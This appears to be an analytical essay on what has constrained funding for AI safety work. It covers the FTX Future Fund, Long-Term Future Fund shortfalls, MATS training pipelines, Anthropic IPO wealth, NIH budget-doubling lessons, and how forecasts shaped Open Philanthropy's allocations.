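A funder could learn much more by following the projects it rejected. One reader of the Future Fund's update suggested comparing projects that scored just above and just below the cut-off for funding. If the cut-off is seven, projects that score 6.9 and 7.1 are almost alike when they apply, but only those that score 7.1 get money. Comparing the two groups a few years later would let the fund estimate what its grants achieved at the cut-off. If those grants achieved a great deal, the bar was too high and the fund should have spent more. The reader also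 suggested approving some grants at random, which would allow a similar comparison.

Funders rarely publish the applications they receive. A commenter on *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round* noted that the Future Fund's chief executive had written that applications would not be made public. This is reasonable, since applicants may not want employers or rivals to read their plans, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the 280 promising rejects were weak projects or missed opportunities.

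### The search for new founders

The Future Fund hoped its call would attract capable outsiders, such as technology founders who had read about catastrophic risks and wanted to start something, but few applied. Most of the applications that interested the fund came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to the effective altruism community. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at the start, whereas the fund wanted projects that began small and could grow after showing some success.

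The call was open for three weeks, which one commenter pointed out is a short time for someone with a full-time job to design an organisation. Another commenter followed FTX's founder on Twitter and still did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. A longer and better advertised call might have found more people, so the result may be weaker evidence than it looks that money alone does not produce founders.

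Coefficient Giving, which had far more experience with AI safety, made the same complaint in December 2025 in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. On 25 January 2026 it closed its open call for AI governance work.

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep that call open indefinitely. Applicants spent about an hour on a first form, and most could expect an answer within a week. Staff could also pass strong proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists. Coefficient closed the call because it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself, according to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. It was excited about the applications it had funded and expected its giving to AI governance to grow in 2026.

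Coefficient closed its open call while planning to spend more, so it was not short of money. It gave up a source of good grants because it thought the same staff could do more good by recruiting founders, even though that work is slow. In 2022 the Future Fund had similarly estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as its open call. Neither funder had yet seen how most of its grants would turn out, so both were comparing the results they expected.

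### A hundred part-time grantmakers

The FTX Future Fund preferred *regranting*, in which a fund gives outsiders a budget and lets them choose the grants. According to the fund's own account, *The Future Fund's regranting program*, the program began with 21 independent, part-time grantmakers. By early April 2022 the fund had recruited more than 100 and set aside over $100 million for them. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the lower end. Staff checked each proposed grant mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours.

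By mid-June these regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, including 60 for AI worth $11 million. The fund thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and that they were about as good as those it found in other ways. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

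Regranting also took less than half as much of the fund's own staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' time. The regranting program suggests that a fund can add grantmaking capacity quickly if it is willing to delegate. In about six weeks, the Future Fund had recruited more part-time regrantors, across all its causes, than the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers that Hazell estimated worldwide in 2026.

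More than half of them, however, had made no grants by June. The most active had spent their whole budgets and received new ones. Having money and permission to give it away was not enough to make someone a productive grantmaker, at least in the first few months.

Even with regrantors, the fund gave out most of its money conventionally. Its staff made 25 grants, worth $73 million of the $132 million total, to projects they already knew about. Only one of the 25 was for AI. Across all three methods, AI received 76 grants but only $20 million.

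At that pace the Future Fund would have given AI safety about $60 million in a year, close to the $72 million or more that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. A second large funder could therefore find many AI projects it considered worth supporting, which shows that the existing funders had not used up the supply of grantees. But the Future Fund added money and grantmakers and made applying easier all at once, so its results cannot show which of these had been lacking.

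### When FTX collapsed

The FTX exchange failed in November 2022, and the Future Fund could not keep promises it had made to grantees. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited those affected to apply for help. Its form asked how much the Future Fund had committed but not paid.

FTX's collapse is a useful test because it took away money without giving anyone a reason to think AI was less dangerous. The researchers were still there, and most had already passed one funder's review. If grantees or risk estimates had been the only limits on spending, other funders would have replaced the lost grants and the total would have stayed about the same. But Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen, it raised its bar for grants, and its technical grants fell in 2023, so at least for that year, the available money limited what the field received.

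The effect was probably worse than if the Future Fund had never existed. The fund had encouraged people to change careers and start organisations. When it disappeared, they still needed salaries, so more applicants competed for the money that remained.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's missing $4 million

Many of those applicants wanted small grants, the Long-Term Future Fund's speciality. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) shows how quickly demand had grown. In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year from March 2022, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, well above the $5 million to $6 million of a more ordinary year.

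Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund had quadrupled, and the share it accepted had nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. If most of the new applicants had been weak, that share should have fallen, unless the fund lowered its standards. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund responded fairly quickly, in a median of 29 days, and accepted half of the applications it did not immediately reject.

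In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money. Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, calculated that over the next six months the fund should spend $1 million a month, plus a total of $200,000 on running costs. The fund expected to receive only $2.1 million in that time, which left a gap of $4.1 million.

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that good grants were stuck because the fund had no money for them. Many of the applicants had just finished a training programme for AI safety researchers and wanted to continue their projects, so they could not wait long. He thought the next $1.3 million in grants would be among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications in a batch he had reviewed, more than the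 fund could afford.

These statements were part of an appeal for donations, like several of the statements about staff shortages, and deserve similar caution. But Habryka also told donors that he was unsure about the fund's future and about the value of giving it more than roughly $2 million. The size of the gap also depended on the fund's bar for grants, which it had set after FTX collapsed, based on how much money the field had left. A lower bar would have made the gap larger.

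At the same time, Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but did not have the staff to judge many small grants. Muehlhauser expected a new recruit at Coefficient to give away at least $30 million in their first year, which would take about 800 grants of $37,000, the approximate average at the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient therefore preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year in its AI governance call and wrote that other funders should ideally support smaller projects.

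Open Philanthropy could have avoided most of this work by giving the Long-Term Future Fund one large grant. It had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022. But in 2023 both organisations wanted the fund to be more independent, and Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation from the fund's decisions. It replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

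Under this arrangement, until the fund reached the limit, it lost $3 for every $1 less that donors gave. Donations had already been low, which Linch and calebp blamed partly on the collapse of FTX and on falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. A fall in small donors' wealth could therefore leave a good $37,000 project unfunded, even though a funder with billions wanted to spend more on the same cause. The shortage came from how the two funders divided the work and chose to share the cost.

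Donors closed most of the gap within two weeks. By 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, and matching funds brought the total to $3.3 million. One of the managers then judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, although it could still make good use of more.

The quick recovery shows that the shortage was small. The fund's target came to about $12 million a year, little more than 1% of what Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to give to AI safety in 2026. Good small projects were waiting for money, but a few million dollars was enough to pay for most of them. A funder who wants to give away hundreds of millions needs much larger projects, or many more small ones and people to evaluate them.

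### New wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are now creating donors with far more money than FTX offered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard put the value at $112 billion at the offering price (2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If the founders gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would outspend Good Ventures' expected total for 2026. The company has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a new public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Five percent of the company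 is worth about $75 billion at that price.

Little of this can have reached AI safety groups yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The founders are not bound to give, because Anthropic describes their pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

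The amounts also depend on the share price. In October, the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price. Less than a month later it was worth 40% more, although nobody had promised any more shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the public-benefit fund and the company's programme to match employees' donations, at up to three to one, also depend on the price.

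The donors also haven't committed the money to AI safety. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of it, and Pollard reports that the donors' priorities are still uncertain. Their estimates of the risk could therefore matter a great deal. An Anthropic employee who becomes rich in 2027 will have no annual AI safety budget to defend and no staff who already specialise in it, so one who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may fund malaria nets instead.

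The new wealth will also make the grant records harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rise when investors expect its AI to become more powerful and profitable, and the same progress may lead people to think AI is more dangerous. AI safety grants and risk estimates could then rise together even if no donor used a risk estimate to set a budget.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year, according to Manifund. Manifund counts two people working on the foundation's AI safety grants and guesses that these grants will total $250 million in 2026. Each person would have to average $125 million, several times as much as a grantmaker at Coefficient. They could do so by making a few very large grants or by giving money to other funders to distribute, as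 the Future Fund did when it gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million.

Coefficient Giving has been trying to prepare grantees for all this money. It argues that organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. In the budget model, Coefficient is paying now to increase how much money the field can use later. But organisations may grow in expectation of donations that never arrive. After FTX, some grantees had to look for new funding after making commitments based on promised money, and a revocable pledge of shares could put others in the same position.

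The restrictions on Anthropic's staff will end in spring, which will repeat the experiment of 2022 on a larger scale. If the main limit is a shortage of grantmakers and founders, much of what the staff set aside for AI safety will probably stay in donor-advised funds while advisers look for projects. If existing groups are short of money, as Scott Alexander believed, they should be able to hire and expand soon after the donations arrive.

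## Whether money can produce more researchers and organisations

A shortage of grantees can limit spending for long only if funders cannot fix it with money. A funder can pay to train researchers, hire people away from other jobs, or find founders and help them set up organisations. If this works within a year or two, a funder that raises its risk estimate and wants to spend more will soon be able to, but if it takes ten years, the higher estimate will change spending little in the meantime.

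### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese has counted AI safety workers twice. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he gives totals of about 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025, counting two half-time workers as one. That is growth of about 40% a year. The number of technical workers doubled from 300 to 600, growing 26% a year, while the number of policy and other non-technical workers rose from 100 to 500, growing 71% a year.

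McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many people each employed, mostly from their websites. This misses people who do safety research elsewhere, and he suspects that the number in universities has grown faster. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the 2025 list gave the centre 10 technical workers when it had about 18, and that it left out many Chinese groups. McAleese may also have overcounted some groups. He listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. If he missed the same share of the field both times, his growth rate is still right, but if he searched more thoroughly in 2025, the growth would look faster than it was.

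Funding has grown faster than the number of workers. Coefficient expected its grants for technical research, security and field-building to increase about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the number of workers grew by 40% a year, it would almost double in that time, so grants per worker would about triple. Some of the extra money can pay for computers, higher salaries or work in later years, but spending most of it would require new people.

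AI safety has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier. Some people take several fellowships in a row and others will leave, but the field can attract and train newcomers faster than it has been employing them.

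### What employers say they lack

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations in the effective altruism community whether people or money limited them more, and it reported the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). In a later survey, described in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, it asked how much an employer would need in donations to make up for losing its latest hire.

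According to *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, the median leader surveyed in 2017 and 2018 would have given up several hundred thousand dollars to keep a junior employee and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organisations together hired only about 30 to 50 people in a year, and they turned away some candidates who looked qualified. The leaders may have exaggerated. They may also have been valuing people who had already proved themselves, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they would pay for a stranger. The survey also isn't good evidence about AI safety, because only five of the 37 respondents in 80,000 Hours (2018) worked at organisations devoted to AI.

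*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Junior researchers were not on that list. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers mainly wanted people who could lead work without much help.

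An organisation's needs also depend on its size. MATS's 2024 paper *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* found that groups with fewer than ten staff most wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly, while groups with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for managers and communicators. A funder that pays small groups to expand can therefore turn a shortage of researchers into a shortage of managers. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, described research management as a substantial bottleneck to 80,000 Hours in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*.

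In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations that had the money to hire still passed over promising juniors and looked for people who needed little supervision. A few large organisations had time to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Teichman reports impressions rather than counts, and spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. But MATS is a training programme and has little to gain from reporting that employers cannot absorb its graduates, which makes the finding more believable.

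Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for newcomers, made a stronger claim in spring 2026: "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." They wrote that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for programme managers, recruiters and similar staff often attract five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people apply. They were advertising a new residency for such staff, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

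Their figures can also support the view that money helps. By their count, about 20 fellowships train 2,000 to 2,500 researchers a year, while seven train about 300 people for all other work. Researchers became plentiful where funders had paid for years of training, and hardly anyone has yet tried paying to train managers. The residency, which planned to take 15 to 30 people for three months from June 2026, is a small test of whether that would work.

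### From a grant to a working researcher

MATS is the best documented attempt to turn grants into researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, and the first five fellows started at least two years later, in the winter of 2021–22. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 people and was moving to three cohorts a year.

A programme that already exists works much faster:

| Step | Time |
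|---|---|
| The funder investigates, approves and pays a grant | 2 to 4 months |
| MATS takes applications and selects fellows (mid-December to early April) | 3½ months |
| Fellows wait for the June start | 2 months |
| Fellows do a research project with a mentor | 3 months |
| Total | about a year |

The selection dates come from MATS and are for its summer 2026 cohort. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager's help.

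After that year the field has a junior researcher. Some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently. If a junior researcher needs another five years to become a supervisor, which is only a guess, a grant made in early 2027 would produce new juniors in 2028 and new supervisors in about 2033. So money can end a shortage of juniors within an ordinary grant cycle, but a shortage of supervisors could outlast several grant cycles.

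An organisation that already employs many senior researchers can train new ones faster. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its own fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. MATS took four years to train about twice as many. Anthropic's money no doubt helped, but so did already having mentors on staff.

Coefficient Giving cites MATS as an early bet that succeeded and repeats MATS's report that over 80% of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. (Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who wrote this, mentions in a footnote that his wife works at MATS.) If the figure is right, roughly 360 former fellows work in the field, equal to about a third of the people McAleese counted in it in 2025.

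The surveys behind such figures leave a lot of room for error. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 72 of the roughly 157 fellows from the first four programmes (46%) replied, and 56 of those (78%) worked on alignment. The true share of all fellows working on alignment could be as low as 36%, if none of the others did, or as high as 90%, if all of them did. utilistrutil also found at least three former fellows working on making AI more capable. MATS (2026) warns that successful people were more likely to answer its 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents.

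Some fellows would have entered the field without MATS, so even a reliable figure would not measure how many researchers the money added. A funder looking back over ten years naturally picks out a grant that went well, so a fair estimate of what $250,000 buys would also have to include the student projects from 2019 that produced nothing.

### Who MATS turns away

If researchers are scarce, it seems odd that MATS rejects about 19 applicants out of 20. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the applicants for the summer 2026 cohort:

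| Stage | Applicants left |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by an AI model | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors, mostly on scores from an AI model | 804 |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

The mentors ranked only 63 people who did not get an offer, but more applicants were probably suitable, because a mentor with room for one or two fellows has little reason to rank thirty. Funding those 63 would have increased the number of fellows by half and cost about $1.7 million in stipends and computing budgets, a very small sum for a funder that wants to spend a billion.

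MATS has also checked how well it chooses fellows. According to a wider analysis, MATS (2026), information from the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test strongly influenced who got in but did not predict the ratings. Many of the people MATS rejected might therefore have done as well as some of those it accepted.

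Only people who got in have ratings, which is a well-known weakness of this evidence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who scores most, even though it greatly affects who becomes a professional. Similarly, the applications may be good for ruling out people who would have struggled but poor for ranking the rest. MATS could test this by admitting a few applicants at random from those it would otherwise narrowly reject, and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

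Adding up the rejections from every programme also overstates the number of people available, because it counts many people more than once. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), and many people apply to several programmes at once.

Even so, interest is growing. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows completed applications rising from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, though not steadily. The average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts that have ratings, so good applicants show no sign yet of running out.

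*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships nevertheless accept fewer people than they have room for, even though the acceptance rate is often below 3%. A programme with funded places to spare cannot be limited by money. The organisers may be right that the remaining applicants are too weak. But if their selection is about as imprecise as that of MATS, they are rejecting people on poor evidence, and reviewers have only minutes for each application.

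### The applicants' complaint

In the comments on Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers, one applicant accused the whole field of misleading people. The commenter wrote that organisations say they desperately need staff and encourage anyone in doubt to apply, then tell nearly everyone that there were too many applications. When applicants ask why they were rejected, the commenter added, the heads of these programmes say they would love to take everyone eligible but lack the funding. This contradicts what Kairos and Constellation say, although organisers may find it kinder to blame money than to criticise an applicant.

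Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a trial task. If each of the 678 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 and got no offer spent as long, they lost about 15,000 hours in total, or more than seven years of full-time work. One person's record under an earlier selection process is a weak basis for this estimate, but the true total is surely large.

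The complaint and the shortage can both be real. Applicants who have never managed anyone don't help an employer that needs someone to run a research team, however many apply. In its rejection email to would-be grantmakers, Coefficient said that candidates had stood out for earlier involvement in the field, proposals for important, neglected projects, and careful reasoning about uncertain choices. People mostly gain these strengths by doing the work, and the employers who look for them offer few ways to start.

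One commenter suggested letting many people give out very small grants, then giving those who chose well larger budgets and eventually full-time jobs. Another suggested setting a minimum standard and picking at random from everyone who meets it. With either approach, a funder would make some bad grants or weak hires, but it would learn whether its high standards protect quality or mostly keep useful people out. Coefficient cannot learn this from the people it already employs.

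### Searching for founders

Coefficient Giving writes that many of its best grants had no applicant at first. Staff had to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation, and the resulting grant was far above the funding bar. Whether to make grants like these depends very little on the exact risk estimate. If a new organisation would do five times as much good per dollar as the bar requires, the funder should still fund it after halving its estimate of the risk. Doubling that estimate would not make the founder any easier to find.

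Muehlhauser says that much of the success so far has come from people outside his team's networks who went on to build large organisations. The Future Fund had hoped to attract such people with a three-week open call but got few. Capable outsiders apparently exist, but reaching them takes a deliberate search, which money can pay for. In late 2025 Coefficient advertised for recruiters to help find founders, and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

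Starting new organisations produces results more slowly than running a training programme. In March 2026 Coefficient expected that organisations it started that year could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. MATS took about seven years to grow from a student project to three cohorts a year. Coefficient has described its successes but has not said how many of its searches for founders failed or how long they took, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of finding a founder.

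It is uncertain whether founders are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage, and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. It guesses that a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, of which perhaps only a few matter much. The field may have enough potential founders but too little support for them. Incubators and funders want people with a reputation, which is usually built through research fellowships, and these filter out good managers who are not researchers.

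Training researchers also produces some founders. MATS reports that about 10% of its former fellows, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research.

A commenter with experience of incubators doubted that funders should try to create founders. The commenter argued that it is hard to pass a vision on to someone else, and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is usually already doing something just as useful. The second point matters most when the recruit already works in AI safety. If Coefficient persuades a senior safety researcher to start an organisation, the field loses a supervisor. Recruiting from an unrelated industry avoids this loss, which is another reason to search outside the usual networks.

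### When governments paid for more science

Governments have tried to buy more research on a far larger scale. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used a large American survey to study how federal research spending affected scientists' pay. Most research money goes on salaries, and the number of scientists cannot rise quickly, so a significant part of any increase in spending raises their wages. The effect was particularly strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was tied to defence. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise, which makes it less likely that engineers' pay was going up in every field.

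Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money, so some publicly funded research replaced private research.

AI safety funders face a different labour market. The federal government paid for a large share of all American research, whereas AI companies set the pay of people who can do AI research. Coefficient says some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at these companies. Its grants are too small to change pay across that market. Many engineers could move to safety work if someone matched their salaries, and at $1 million each, $1 billion a year would employ 1,000 of them, nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the field in 2025. Goolsbee's warning applies better to the few experienced safety researchers.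 If funders compete to hire them as supervisors, this will raise their pay without adding to their number, at least for some years.

The doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, shows what happens to jobs. The budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, and scientists had not expected it. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, give the immediate results:

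| | 1995–1998, average | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 24,355 | 34,710 | +43% |
| Grants awarded | 7,080 | 10,393 | +47% |
| Share of applications funded | 29% | 30% | almost none |
| Average grant, in 1995 dollars | $255,000 | $313,000 | +23% |

Applications grew almost as fast as the number of grants, so the NIH had no trouble finding applicants for the money. The steady success rate does not prove that the extra applications were as good as the old ones, because the NIH aims for a particular rate.

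Hur and colleagues then asked whether the money made young scientists more productive. They compared surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, covering 3,669 postdocs (people with doctorates who hold temporary research jobs), and allowed for differences in age, family and university. Postdocs stayed in these jobs longer after the increase. On average they did not publish significantly more, although immigrants with permanent residence did. Other things also changed in those years. And total research still grows if there are more researchers and each publishes as much as before.

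*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the number of postdocs grew rapidly while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Doctoral training takes years, so laboratories filled many of the new jobs with people trained abroad, as *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains. AI safety also seems to be gaining many junior researchers but has few people to supervise them. In the short run, it too will have to find most of its experienced staff outside the field.

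Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. They also cite a study of NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000 that compared scientists who just won a grant with those who just missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. A reader had urged the Future Fund to make a similar comparison. Some of the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere, which is harder for an AI safety researcher when one funder supplies most of the grants.

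The worst effects came after the increase stopped. Allowing for the rising cost of research, NIH spending fell by about 11% by 2007, but scientists sent in more applications than ever. The success rate for previous NIH grant holders fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, about 60,000 scientists applied in the five years ending in 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015, but only about 27,500 received grants in each period. The generous funding had produced more scientists than later budgets could support, and money became the binding constraint.

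Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash with a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new entrants. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To double in five years by adding 200 researchers a year, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000 researchers and stops growing, it needs only 100 entrants a year, so about two-thirds fewer people can find jobs in the field than the year before.

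If the field takes ten years to double, the peak is 195 entrants instead of 290. If disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, as many such models assume, doubling in five years also causes twice as much total disruption as doubling in ten.

The advice to grow slowly fits medicine better than AI safety. Researchers will still want to cure cancer in 2050, but a funder who thinks an AI catastrophe could come within five years has good reason to grow the field quickly, even if that wastes money and damages careers. In a shorter article, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen themselves accept that a sharp increase in funding is sometimes better. They also suggest setting aside part of each grant to support researchers when funding levels off. Such a reserve would suit AI safety, because the field's next donors hold shares that could lose half their value.

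### Buying research with computing power

A funder that cannot find more researchers could pay for more computing power, which experiments on AI models need and which companies sell in large quantities. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing, or about $1.4 million for 120 fellows. Giving them ten times as much computing would cost another $13 million without adding any fellows, though it would help only those with experiments worth making ten times larger. The projects that Kairos and Constellation proposed for their residents in 2026 included a shared computing fund for independent researchers and a study of whether the field needs its own cluster of computers. Setting up and running the fund would require the same managers whom Kairos and Constellation describe as scarce.

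Computing power can also run AI systems that do research. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a funder could soon buy most kinds of technical safety work by paying for computing time. Coefficient has considered how to use AI labour for safety, but wrote in March that a good theoretical paper on the subject is still far from an actual funding plan. It wanted to hire researchers to work out such a plan.

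Teichman's interviews give some idea of what people still had to do in late 2025. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and AI agents were building entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors, because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good questions and judge the answers.

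This judgement limits what money can buy. Suppose a researcher spends 20% of the week choosing experiments and checking results, and 80% carrying the experiments out. If AI does the 80% instantly, the researcher can produce at most five times as much, however much computing the funder buys. If working with AI doubles the time spent choosing and checking, the limit falls to two and a half times. AI systems have improved greatly since Teichman's interviews, so the human share may already be smaller, especially where a computer can test the result. That share is harder to shrink in safety research, because a researcher cannot accept an AI system's assessment of whether AI systems are safe without checking it.

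Even a gain of two and a half times could let a funder short of senior researchers get much more work from existing supervisors, without waiting until 2033 for new ones. But juniors have usually become supervisors by doing the kind of work that AI is taking over. A funder that buys computing power instead of hiring juniors may get more research now but have fewer people able to check it later.

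## Where funders tied their budgets to the probability of catastrophe

A shortage of staff and grantees explains much about how fast funders have spent their money, but two large funders also believed that their AI forecasts affected where it went. Both offered prizes to anyone who could change those forecasts, which would have made little sense if new forecasts could not affect their grants.

### How a forecast could change Open Philanthropy's budget

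Open Philanthropy practised *worldview diversification*, dividing its money among several outlooks on what matters morally and what a donor can achieve. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on dividing the money, described three outlooks in early 2021. The long-term outlook gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future, so it favours preventing existential catastrophes. The second focuses on helping people in the near term. The third includes animals, which are so numerous that they become its main focus.

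A funder could instead compare what is at stake under each outlook on a common scale and give all its money to the one with the most at stake. Cotra thought that most reasonable ways to do this would favour the long-term outlook, because the future population could be enormous. Dividing the money according to how plausible each outlook seems avoids making the whole budget depend on one philosophical argument.

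A forecast about AI can affect this division in two ways. If powerful AI is coming soon, AI safety deserves a larger share of the long-term money. The long-term outlook may also deserve a larger share of the total, because the danger would be more urgent and today's donors could better foresee what would help. Some people prefer the near-term outlooks because they doubt that anyone can do much about existential risk. Evidence that the risk from AI is large, or that money can reduce it, would weaken that objection.

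Suppose a funder has $1 billion to give. It allocates 40% to work on the long-term future and gives AI safety 60% of that, or $240 million. If the funder came to expect AI sooner, it might raise those shares to 50% and 75%, which would increase the AI safety budget by 56% to $375 million. But doubling the estimated risk would probably not double the long-term share, because that share also depends on whether a life in the distant future matters as much as one today, which a forecast cannot settle.

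In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning a large increase in giving so that Moskovitz and Tuna could give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and it had to decide which worldviews to fund with the increase. Cotra described when transformative AI would arrive as roughly the most urgent empirical question that could affect how the budget was spent, and she spent about two years on a forecast.

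Cotra's forecast gave a median date of about 2055 for transformative AI and a 12% to 15% chance of it by 2036. She had previously guessed 20% or 25% for 2036, so the research made her expect it somewhat later. Karnofsky had assumed at least 10%. The forecast was so close to this old Open Philanthropy assumption that it gave the funder little reason to change how it divided its money.

In February of that year, Cotra told Kokotajlo that the median of 2032 he had imagined would have mattered more. She added that her colleagues were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines.

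Her own forecast has since moved about that far. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work. Her earlier report used a slightly different milestone, defining transformative AI by a tenfold rise in economic growth. Open Philanthropy's AI spending rose over the same years, but the increase has several possible explanations.

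In 2021, Cotra also described the lack of suitable grantees as a major obstacle to Open Philanthropy's spending. She said it was finding far fewer long-term grants than it wanted because the fields were small. Open Philanthropy could use a forecast to decide how much to allocate to long-term grants over several decades, but the supply of grantees determined how much it could spend that year.

### The $200 trillion last dollar

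The supply of projects could also affect how Open Philanthropy divided its money among outlooks. The case for doubling an outlook's budget is weaker if the extra money could not be used well. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to know whether its whole fortune could be spent well on projects that fit the long-term outlook.

The answer depended on the value of the *last dollar*, the least valuable dollar that a funder expects to spend. Karnofsky thought that every grant should ideally do at least as much good per dollar as that one. For the near-term outlook, cash transfers through GiveDirectly gave a rough minimum for the last dollar's value, since there are so many poor people that even a very large donor could keep giving at about the same benefit per dollar.

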